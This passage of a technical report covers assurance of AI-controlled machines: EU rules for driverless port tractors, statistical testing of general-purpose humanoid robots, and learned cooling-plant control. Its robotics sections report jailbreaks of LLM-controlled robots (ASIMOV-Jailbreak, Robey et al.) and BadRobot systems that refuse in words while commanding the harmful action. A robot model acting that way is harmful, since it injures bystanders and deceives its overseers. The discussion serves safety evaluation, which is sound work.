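| What TÜV SÜD assessed | Safety and cybersecurity concept | Tractor system, in a type examination | Safety architecture, including the AI |
| Sites | Container terminal near Tallinn | Gated industrial sites | Ports, distribution centres and yards |
| What stops the tractor | Hazard zone monitor; use of AI not published | Separate path, probably conventional | AI; any conventional backup not published |

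The American company Outrider also uses separate safety mechanisms. *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment* (Osborne, 2025) reports that the company has 14 of them, which can override unsafe behaviour and stop the vehicle. Outrider counts more than 200,000 hazards, 40 times as many as Fernride. The ratio doesn't measure thoroughness, because one company may list "tractor hits pedestrian" once while another lists it separately for every speed, load and type of weather.

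### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most machines sold in the EU, from chainsaws to industrial robots, but not aircraft or vehicles approved for the road under other EU laws.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For products on a list of riskier types, they may have to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products. TÜV SÜD was the first notified body under the new Regulation.

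The list has two parts. Manufacturers can still assess their own Part B products, which include devices that detect people, if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. Part A products always need a notified body.

Two of the six entries in Part A cover machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One entry is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine. In the second case, the notified body has to assess only the learning system.

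A network that stops a tractor for people clearly performs a safety function, but one that plans routes does so only if the manufacturer also relies on it to keep the tractor out of areas where people walk.

The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines the design as a type, and the manufacturer then makes sure that every copy matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, the notified body checks each machine individually, which suits a one-off machine better than a fleet.

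Self-driving tractors must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. Where relevant, a remote supervisor must be able to stop and start the tractor or send it to a safe position, and the tractor must not run while this supervision is off. The tractor's own control system must perform the safety functions even when the supervisor gives a command, so the supervisor can't make the tractor drive into a person its sensors have detected.

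Remote supervision is a weak defence against missed detections, because the supervisor may react too late or be watching another vehicle. At Fernride, one operator is responsible for four trucks.

### Does a network frozen after training count as "self-evolving"?

Engineers usually train a network and fix its weights before installing it, so it doesn't learn while the machine is working. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it's unclear whether such a network belongs in Part A.

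Driverless tractors are not themselves on the list, so if a frozen network doesn't count as self-evolving, a company that builds one into its own tractor could apparently assess the tractor without a notified body. If the company sold the same network separately as a device for detecting people, the network would fall under Part B and need a notified body unless harmonised standards covered it fully.

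Those standards are not ready for AI. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a review of about 670 existing standards, which will be restricted where they don't cover new requirements such as AI safety.

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" supports a narrow reading, since a frozen network stays the same until someone replaces it. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), as adopted, also supports this reading, because it excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" and a frozen network no longer learns.

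But the exclusion goes on to describe software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A neural network learns to recognise people from training data rather than being programmed to. The preamble also cites data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons why self-evolving systems need outside assessment. A frozen network depends on its data too, and is as hard to understand as one that is still learning.

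Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for this broader reading. In its view, the deciding factor is whether a system's behaviour came from learning, regardless of when the learning took place. Intertek sells assessments and would gain customers if more products needed them, but its argument fits well with the reasons given in the preamble. Newman also reads the law broadly, telling Browning that machinery relying on machine learning for safety "can no longer be self-declared".

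The narrow reading, that Part A covers only systems that learn during use, is harder to defend because the Regulation also forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, where this could create a hazard. A detector that kept adjusting itself while the tractor drove among people would have great difficulty meeting that requirement, so under the narrow reading Part A would cover almost nothing that a manufacturer could sell.

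The broader reading therefore seems more likely to prevail, but the question isn't settled. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on November 11, 2026, that the editors of the Commission's guide had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be binding, so a court may have to decide.

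Business Quarter mentions tools for checking each release of Oxa's software before it goes into use, so Oxa's networks probably learn between releases and not while driving. If TÜV SÜD, a notified body, certified them as self-evolving systems, it accepted the broader reading. Oxa may also have wanted a certificate to show customers and insurers, whether or not the law required one.

Manufacturers with older certificates face the same uncertainty. The European Commission told its expert group that certificates under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but that products must meet any new AI and cybersecurity requirements that apply to them. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate for those requirements. Embotech's certificate is called an "EC-Type Examination", a term from the old directive. If Embotech's safety path is conventional, the company may need a supplement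 for cybersecurity but not for AI.

### Records and software updates

The Regulation also requires self-evolving machines to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year. A log of the safety software versions installed after sale must remain available for five years. If a tractor hits someone, investigators could see which version was running and perhaps what it had detected. Such records would have been useful after the Cruise crash.

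But the records serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the law. The Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them and does not specify how detailed they must be. "No obstacle detected" would be a record of a decision, but it would not help an investigator work out why the network failed to detect a person standing in full view.

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine again. But the legal definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a scheduled update with a retrained network would normally fall outside it. The manufacturer has to consider such updates in its original risk assessment, before the new network exists.

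Type examination provides a further check, since the manufacturer must tell the notified body about changes that could affect whether the product meets the law, and must get additional approval for them. Deciding which changes qualify is difficult. An update that reduces false alarms by making the network wait for one more camera frame adds half a metre to the stopping distance at 5 metres per second, even though it may look harmless.

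## Testing general-purpose robots that have no fixed task

General-purpose robots have no fixed job. They attempt tasks that their owners describe in ordinary words, such as folding a shirt, unloading a dishwasher or sorting car parts, with mixed success. Engineers can work out a port tractor's hazards by studying how it tows trailers, because that is its only job, but no manufacturer can test every request a general-purpose robot might receive. The safety evidence therefore also has to cover tasks that nobody has tried.

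### From an instruction to a movement

Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start from a model that already handles text and pictures. For the first version of Gemini Robotics, Google added physical movement as a new type of output to its Gemini 2.0 model, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*.

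The network cuts each camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also turns the words of the instruction, and often the current angles of the robot's joints, into lists of numbers. Its layers then combine these lists, so that both the words "red cup" and the patches that show the cup influence the robot's movement.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) generated movements as if they were words. It divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and output one number for each direction, each rotation and the gripper. If one command can move the hand up to 10 centimetres either way, a step is about 0.8 millimetres. π0 (2024), from the American company Physical Intelligence, instead starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a sequence of 50 commands, enough for about a second of movement. The robot carries out part of the sequence before it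 calculates a new one. If that part lasts half a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 50 centimetres before the network can respond to a person who has just reached in.

An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a person steers the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times, and the network learns to link images to movements by imitating these demonstrations. The interviewee also learned that Physical Intelligence's robots insert keys and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, with no force sensing. If such a robot presses on a hand that its cameras can't see, the network has no measurement of the force.

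General language models can control robots too. The AI company Anthropic found that the models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that developers have already trained to move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that the models respond slowly because their reasoning and the internet connection delay each command. A robot that waits several seconds for its next command needs a faster system to stop it if a child gets in its way.

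### Why a list of approved tasks is not enough

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* reports that the company's models can do tasks they were not trained on. This ability is their main selling point, but it makes them hard to assess. If a robot can handle 100 objects, perform 20 actions and put things in 50 places, its owner can give it 100,000 different instructions. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, can run 480 real trials a day on six robot stations, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). At that pace, testing each instruction 30 times would take 17 years.

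It is also hard to judge a task's danger from its name. "Put the cup on the table" is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the cup contains bleach and a child is sitting at the table. If the task is on a list of permitted tasks, the robot is allowed to do it in both situations.

The robot's body can change as well. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can adapt to a new machine within hours. Its successor runs both a humanoid with five-fingered hands and a two-armed machine with simple grippers. A movement that is safe with a soft gripper may be unsafe with a metal hand.

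The models change faster than anyone could test them at this scale. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control models across several benchmarks. Nine of the top ten models in November had come out within the previous three months, and the top two were general language models.

A manufacturer can still set limits that apply to every task, such as a maximum force, a maximum speed and a ban on handling chemicals. It can also restrict a general-purpose robot to one job and assess it like any other machine, but the robot then loses most of what makes it useful.

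### The 96% at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The company had tested it on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and placed each in the right container. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

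The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line was running, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The number of trials makes a large difference to what 96% can prove:

| Successes | Trials | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25 | 80% to 99.9% |
| 96 | 100 | 90% to 99% |
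| 960 | 1,000 | 95% to 97% |

The definition of success matters just as much. Neither 凤凰网科技 nor Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) explains whether a success meant placing one bracket correctly or finishing a whole set. For a set of ten brackets, a 96% success rate per bracket means the robot completes only about 66% of sets without an error, while a 96% rate per set means it places about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

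Suppose the robot places one bracket every 20 seconds and fails at 4% of them. In an eight-hour shift it handles 1,440 brackets and makes about 58 errors, or one every eight minutes. If a worker needs two minutes to correct each error, that adds up to nearly two hours. That may be acceptable in a proof of concept, which is how Google DeepMind describes the trial, but it would be a poor result for a finished product.

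Most of these errors would be misplaced or dropped brackets, which injure nobody, so the 96% figure is almost useless for judging safety. A robot could place every bracket correctly and still hit a worker with its elbow. To judge the risk of injury, Mercedes-Benz would need to know how often the robot touched a person and with how much force, how often it lost its balance, and how close people were allowed to come.

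The result doesn't transfer to other tasks either. In laboratory tests reported in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Success rates can differ widely even between opposite versions of the same task. In July the previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

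### What 61 out of 100 can show

Two weeks later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test with a known number of trials. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes.

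Chance alone could have moved that number by several points. The 95% interval contains every true success rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 0.61. Its ends are the solutions of

$$|0.61 - p| = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

which are 0.51 and 0.70. A model that scored 55 in the same test might therefore be just as good.

This calculation treats the 100 episodes as independent, but they come from only ten tasks. A model that always succeeds at six of them, always fails at three and succeeds at the last in one of ten attempts would also score 61. Repeating the test would give nearly the same score, so for these ten tasks the result is more certain than the interval suggests. The success rate on new tasks is much less certain, because the evidence amounts to roughly six successes in ten, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%. A developer who wants to show that a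 robot is good at tasks in general should therefore add more tasks before adding more repetitions.

A success rate also doesn't show how the other 39 episodes ended. Putting a box on the wrong shelf and falling onto a worker each count as one failure. Simulation also can't show how a real robot behaves when a motor overheats or a foot slips on a wet floor.

### How to run a fair trial

Small differences in the setup can change a robot's success rate. The person laying out the objects may place them slightly better for the model they hope will win. Sunlight may reach the table partway through the test, or the gripper may wear. In Google DeepMind's November comparison, an earlier model never swept rubbish into a dustpan, though it scored 32% on a dustpan task in its July results. The robot, its hands or the exact model presumably differed between the two tests.

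The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) shows how to control for such effects. The researchers tested whether large behaviour models, which are networks trained on demonstrations of many different tasks, outperform networks trained on a single task. They ran the networks in random order so that changes in lighting or wear affected all of them alike. They also set up the objects in matching positions for each network and decided in advance what counted as success. The people running the robot did not know which network was in control.

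The researchers ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones, typically 50 real and 200 simulated trials for each network and task. They found that networks already trained on many tasks needed a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task.

Fifty trials are often too few to compare two good models. If one model succeeds 70% of the time and another 60%, testers need about 356 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 90% and 60%, 32 trials of each are enough.

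Many published comparisons fall short of this. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* calls it an upset that Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 76.28% to 75.99% on RoboColiseum, a simulated test. If these were simple success rates, confirming such a small difference would take about 340,000 trials of each model. In another RoboColiseum experiment, the robot put a block in a box in all four layouts when the model had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when the record was removed. It is plausible that the record helped, since the robot kept repeating the same failed movement without it. But if the record made no difference, six successes in eight runs would still split four to two, in one direction or the other, about 43% of the time.

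XDOF runs a stronger test, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each and people label every failed grasp and collision. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. With 480 trials, the 95% interval is about four percentage points either way, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance. The collision labels may be more useful for assessing safety than the success rate, if XDOF also records what the robot hit and how hard.

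### How well simulators predict real results

Researchers can measure how well simulated results apply to real robots by running the same models on the same tasks in both settings. Xuanlin Li and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). They closely matched the simulation's images and arm movements to those of the real robot. For one type of robot, the correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged about 0.9.

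A correlation of 1 means that the pairs of simulated and real results lie on a straight line, not that the two results in each pair are equal. If three models succeed at 40%, 60% and 80% of tasks in a simulator and at 20%, 30% and 40% in reality, the correlation is perfect even though every simulated success rate is double the real one. A high correlation therefore helps a developer choose the better model, but a safety assessor cannot work out from it how often that model will fail.

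Testers can correct for differences between simulation and the real world by running some scenes in both. If 1,000 simulated trials give 90% success, and 50 scenes run in both settings show real success 10 points lower, a better estimate of real success is 80%. The accuracy of that estimate depends mostly on the 50 pairs, so another million simulated trials would hardly improve it.

Conventional simulators calculate motion from equations, which works badly for cloth, liquids and soft food. A learned world model instead generates video of what the robot's cameras would probably record after each movement. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team compared a world model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of its robot software on five tasks. The model could predict which versions would do better. The team also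 used it to look for unsafe behaviour. This is a good use because testers can add a person's hand to a generated scene without putting a real one at risk.

But a generated video can also get physical contact wrong, and contact matters most for safety. If the robot's finger passes through a glass in the video, the test will miss that the real glass would have tipped over. World models are therefore better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. When a generated scene shows a failure, engineers can check for it on the real robot, but a clean result may only mean that the video was wrong.

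Simulated images are also cleaner than real ones. When RoboColiseum's testers added noise to the images and partly covered the simulated lens, all four language models scored lower. A factory camera collects oil and dust, so an evaluation should include noisy and partly blocked images from the start.

### Safe movement and safe judgement

A robot can hurt someone by moving too fast, gripping too hard or falling. Engineers can measure and limit these hazards without knowing what task the robot is doing. Sensors in the joints can stop an arm that meets resistance, and a separate controller can cap its speed when a person is near.

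Limits on force and speed don't prevent a robot from putting a cup of bleach next to a child, because the arm can do this slowly and without touching anyone. To avoid this harm, the robot has to recognise the bleach and the child and predict what the child may do. Engineers call this semantic safety, because the danger comes from what the objects mean to people rather than from physical forces. A robot with excellent judgement can still trip over a cable, so an assessor needs evidence of both semantic and physical safety.

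The best-known tests of judgement are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the first, for which Pierre Sermanet and colleagues generated dangerous situations from real images and from American hospitals' injury reports. The model decides whether an action would be acceptable, and testers compare its answers with people's judgements. Agreement was highest, at 84.3%, when the model also received a written set of rules generated for the purpose.

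Hospital reports are a good starting point because they describe how people get hurt, including in ways that few engineers would think of. But they describe accidents among humans, and a robot might make mistakes that no person would, such as mistaking a round, sleeping cat for a pan and putting a lid on it.

Google DeepMind later added videos and new kinds of questions to the benchmark. According to IT Brief UK, in July 2026 the company described Gemini Robotics ER 2 as its safest robotics model so far on the benchmark's second version. It also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which includes tests of whether a robot asks for human help when it is uncertain. This ability may matter more than a perfect answer, because a robot that can't tell whether a bottle holds water or bleach can ask instead of guessing.

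The newest scores come from ASIMOV-Jailbreak, published in November 2026. It contains hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as normal requests, across dozens of types of situation. Gemini 4 Argon, a general language model, resisted 99.5% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%. 凤凰网科技 stresses that the higher score does not belong to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the hands. A Gemini Robotics ER model planned the work at Mercedes-Benz. If it was ER 2, the relevant score is 82%, meaning nearly one attack in five succeeded.

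Even 99.5% leaves room for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues got three robots controlled by language models, including a commercial robot dog, to carry out harmful instructions, often with a success rate of 100%.

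### Refusing in words and refraining in action

A model that answers a safety question correctly may still command the wrong movement. *BadRobot* (Hangtao Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that refused a harmful request in words while issuing the commands to carry it out. Developers mainly use text examples to train language models to refuse, so the refusal may not carry over to the part of the output that moves the robot's arm.

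Dividing the work between two models creates another gap. A planner might turn the request about the bleach into three steps: pick up the cup, go to the table, put down the cup. The action model receives each step separately, and none is dangerous on its own. If the planner fails to detect the danger, the action model is unlikely to detect it either. A careful plan can also go wrong if the hand knocks over a bottle on the way.

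A robot can identify an object and still handle it badly. In one RoboColiseum test, a language model identified a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot with both hands only after the testers told it to hold the handles. If the pot had held boiling water, the first attempt could have burned someone, a risk that a written test on what a pot is would not have revealed.

An assessor should therefore score what the robot does. For the bleach example, testers could seat a child-sized dummy at a table, fill a labelled bleach bottle with coloured water, and check whether the cup ends up within the dummy's reach. Half the trials should use drinking water, because a robot that never serves drinks would otherwise get a perfect score. By the 3/p rule, 300 trials without a mistake would show an error rate below 1% for this scene, but other scenes would need their own trials.

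### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

A humanoid needs power to keep its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes it fall. To estimate how hard it lands, treat it as a stiff rod of height $L$ that tips over around its feet. The energy it gains from falling determines the speed of its head when it reaches the floor:

$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples over without bending, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 16 miles an hour. A 70-kilogram robot hits the floor, or a person standing in the way, with about 580 joules of energy, compared with 2.5 joules for an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms moving at 1 metre per second. A real robot's knees would probably buckle and slow the fall, but it would still be by far the most violent movement the robot makes.

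The fall takes about 1.2 seconds from a starting lean of five degrees. An alert person can step back in that time, but someone kneeling beside the robot to free a jammed part probably can't, and that person is also the most likely to have pressed the button.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, also allows an emergency stop that brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. A humanoid could use the delay to crouch or sit down. But if its hand is crushing someone's arm, two more seconds of power could make the injury worse. Engineers can cut power to the arms at once and keep the legs working, though a limp arm drops whatever it was carrying and may upset the robot's balance.

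A controlled stop also depends on parts that may have failed. If the battery dies or the balance software crashes, the robot falls even if someone presses the stop button. Balancing is therefore a safety function in a humanoid, and its sensors, computers and power supply need the same kind of reliability as a tractor's brakes. Developers often train neural networks to do the balancing, so the problem of assuring a learned component applies here too.

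The simplest protection is to keep people farther away than the robot can reach if it falls. For a 1.7-metre robot with its arms stretched out, that can be more than two metres. A scanner can trigger the robot to crouch before anyone comes that close. On flat factory floors, a wide wheeled base removes most of the hazard.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

ISO is still developing its standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, which covers legged robots and also wheeled ones that would tip over without active control. ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025, but that standard suits machines that stay in place when the power goes off.

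Until ISO finishes the new standard, manufacturers have to decide for themselves how to show that their robots are safe. The EU's Machinery Regulation already requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over in use. It also requires an emergency stop to work "without creating additional risks", which rules out simply cutting the power to a walking robot, because the robot can fall. But the Regulation does not specify how often a humanoid may fall, how hard it may land or how a tester should push it. Two manufacturers can therefore use different tests and both call their robots stable.

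Even if finished, ISO 25785-1 would cover only part of the problem. It is about industrial robots, whose users are trained adults, while a household robot would encounter toddlers, dogs and stairs. The standard also deals with balance, so it would not cover other hazards, such as a robot mishandling bleach.

### Injuries and lawsuits

Reliable public evidence of injuries caused by general-purpose robots is scarce. In the best-known lawsuit, filed in November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot company Figure AI, alleged that the company had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. CNBC reported that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called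 his allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court.

The small number of known injuries is weak evidence of low risk. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive, but nobody publishes how many hours these robots work near people, so an injury rate can't be calculated. American employers must report a worker's death to the federal safety agency within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24, but these reports need not include injuries to customers at home.

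## Learned control of cooling plants in buildings and data centres

A bad setting in a cooling plant may take minutes or hours to affect the rooms the plant serves, whereas a humanoid robot hits the floor about a second after it loses its balance. Google has used neural networks to control cooling equipment directly since about 2018, mainly to save electricity, and other companies have followed.

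### How a cooling plant works

Many large buildings use water to carry heat away. A central plant sends cold water to air handlers, where fans blow indoor air across the pipes that carry it. The water returns warmer, and a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, cools it again. The chiller passes the heat to a second loop of water, which carries it to cooling towers outside, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. Pumps circulate the water in both loops.

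Operators choose set points, the target values that simple controllers on the equipment try to reach. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) lists 12 settings for a plant with three chillers. They include the water temperature each chiller should produce (40 to 52°F), the flow to the towers, the pressure that pushes cold water through the building, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use.

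The best value of one setting depends on the others. Running the cooling towers harder uses more power in the towers, but it sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less power. The best number of chillers to run depends on the load. In Luo and colleagues' data, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. (A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat.) In most plants, these choices follow fixed rules that engineers base on physics and experience.

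Limits protect the equipment and the occupants. Water that is too warm can't cool or dry the air properly. Chillers wear out faster if they start and stop often, so one limit allowed them to do so at most once every two hours. In all, Luo and colleagues had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings, such as temperatures and flows.

### How the software picks a setting

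In reinforcement learning, software learns from experience which actions bring the highest reward. In BCOOLER, a system built by Luo and colleagues, the reward rises as the plant's energy use falls. Its neural networks take in 50 sensor readings and a proposed combination of settings. They predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each reading with a limit will reach.

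Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations that satisfy the limits on settings. Ten networks, each trained from a different random start, evaluate every combination. If their predictions of a reading average $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the reading must not exceed $u$, the combination stays in the running only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

BCOOLER then usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagree. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it instead tries a promising combination whose effect is uncertain, to collect new data. The networks retrain daily on the latest results.

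It is hard to learn cause and effect from a plant's old records. Fixed rules leave many settings unchanged for long periods, so early versions of the networks predicted energy use well without taking the proposed settings into account, which made them useless for choosing between settings. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in hotels in *From Data to Valves*. Cooling valves open when rooms are hot, so a model trained on the records can wrongly predict that opening a valve heats the room. Their first simulator, which looked up similar past moments, got the relationship between valve position and energy use backwards on 26 of 45 units.

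Luo and colleagues therefore changed one setting at a time and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They gave these checks more weight than ordinary prediction error when deciding whether to install a new model.

### From advice in 2016 to direct control in 2018

In 2016, DeepMind and Google tested neural networks that recommended settings to the operators of a Google data centre. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, report that the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% and overhead, the energy the site uses beyond what its computers need, by 15%. If overhead equals 12% of the computers' consumption, a 15% cut saves about 1.6% of the site's total electricity. The published graph shows one typical day, with the recommendations switched on and then off, so outsiders can't check how the savings varied with the weather.

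Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that by August 2018 the software was setting the equipment directly in several data centres. The improvement over past performance grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, which they attribute to the growing amount of training data. They measured energy per ton of cooling, which accounts for changes in the total load, but a comparison with the past can't fully separate the effects of better software from those of milder weather or repaired equipment.

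*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, describe their own core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, which supports calling Google's system reinforcement learning. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a separate Google project, software with little prior knowledge learned to regulate cooling on a server floor after a few hours of live exploration.

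BCOOLER's trials provide the best public evidence of energy savings. Working with Trane, a supplier of building controls, Luo and colleagues ran BCOOLER for three months at a university's chiller plant and three months at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Cooling used about 9% less energy under BCOOLER than under Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger.

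### Measuring savings when the weather changes

A cooling plant uses less energy on a cool day, whichever controller runs it. Luo and colleagues therefore alternated daily between BCOOLER and the rule-based controller, and discarded the first two hours after each switch because the previous controller's choices still affected the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within each group.

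An invented example shows why sorting the hours by temperature matters. In cool hours, the plant uses 300 kilowatts under the rules and 255 under the learned controller. In hot hours, it uses 600 under the rules and 580 under the learned controller. If half of the hours run under the rules are cool, but 70% of those run under the learned controller are, a plain average suggests a saving of 22%. Giving cool and hot hours equal weight for both reduces the saving to 7%.

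BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load. In hot weather the equipment runs near full capacity, which leaves fewer options for controlling it. Both trials took place between seasons, so a plant in a hot climate might save less than 9%.

Measured savings also depend on which equipment a trial includes. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated five winter days in a building where an advanced controller heated only one of two zones. The cost of heating that zone fell by 18%. But heat flowed into it from the other zone, which then cost more to heat, so the heating cost for the whole building fell by only 1.5%. Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 covered only part of a building, and none of those corrected for this effect.

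Luo and colleagues controlled whole plants, so they avoided this error. But they counted only the plant's energy. If a controller saves energy by sending out warmer water, the building's fans may use more electricity, which the result doesn't include.

### What operators use in 2025 and 2026

Since a pilot in 2021, Meta has used reinforcement learning software to control how much air fans supply to data-centre servers. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the software cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in one pilot region, and the company was extending it to its other data centres.

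In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller for 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre. It cut cooling energy use by 14% to 21% without breaking any limits. They add that most data centres still use simple, hand-tuned controllers.

Newer projects are mostly still trials. Ali and colleagues' controller has calculated valve positions for 104 units in a hotel since September 2026, but these are not yet applied to the valves. The data-centre operator NTT Data and the air-conditioning maker Daikin planned to start a trial in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real use lags behind the development of algorithms.

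### The layers of protection

Google's system checks each action against hard limits twice. The cloud service uses a list of limits from the operators, and the controller in the data centre then uses its own list before changing anything. The second check still works if the cloud software has a fault or a message arrives corrupted, but both checks fail if they rely on the same sensor and its readings are wrong.

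In an example from Luo and colleagues, the water leaving the plant had to stay at or below 45°F. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the main sensor. This saves energy safely if the chiller's sensor has drifted. If the main sensor has drifted instead, the water is actually at 47°F, but every check based on that sensor still passes.

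The software also discards uncertain actions. BCOOLER's rule leaves a margin of only one standard deviation, so an action that just passes would still break the limit about 16% of the time, if the errors follow a bell curve and the networks' disagreement reflects the errors' true size. Ten networks trained on the same data can also all make the same wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues guarantee that BCOOLER will respect the limits on settings, but not those on the resulting readings. It broke the limits on readings about as often as Trane's rules did. Some of these limits turned out to be too tight, because nobody had needed to write them down so precisely before.

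Operators can override the software at any time. BCOOLER could take control only after an operator flipped a switch, and both companies could end its control whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices. Overriding the software depends on a display that correctly shows which controller is in charge. Tests of the hotel system found a fault in which 78 of 104 units were marked as active although the software was sending no commands. It would be more dangerous if units were marked as inactive while the software was controlling them, because staff would think the old rules were in control.

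The plant returns to its ordinary rules automatically if BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if no combination of settings satisfies all the limits. An operator then has to flip the switch again before BCOOLER can resume. Google's version changes over gradually to avoid a sudden jump in the settings. A driverless car has no fallback as simple as these rules, which have usually run the plant for years. The rules still need working sensors and chillers, so they can't help if that equipment has failed.

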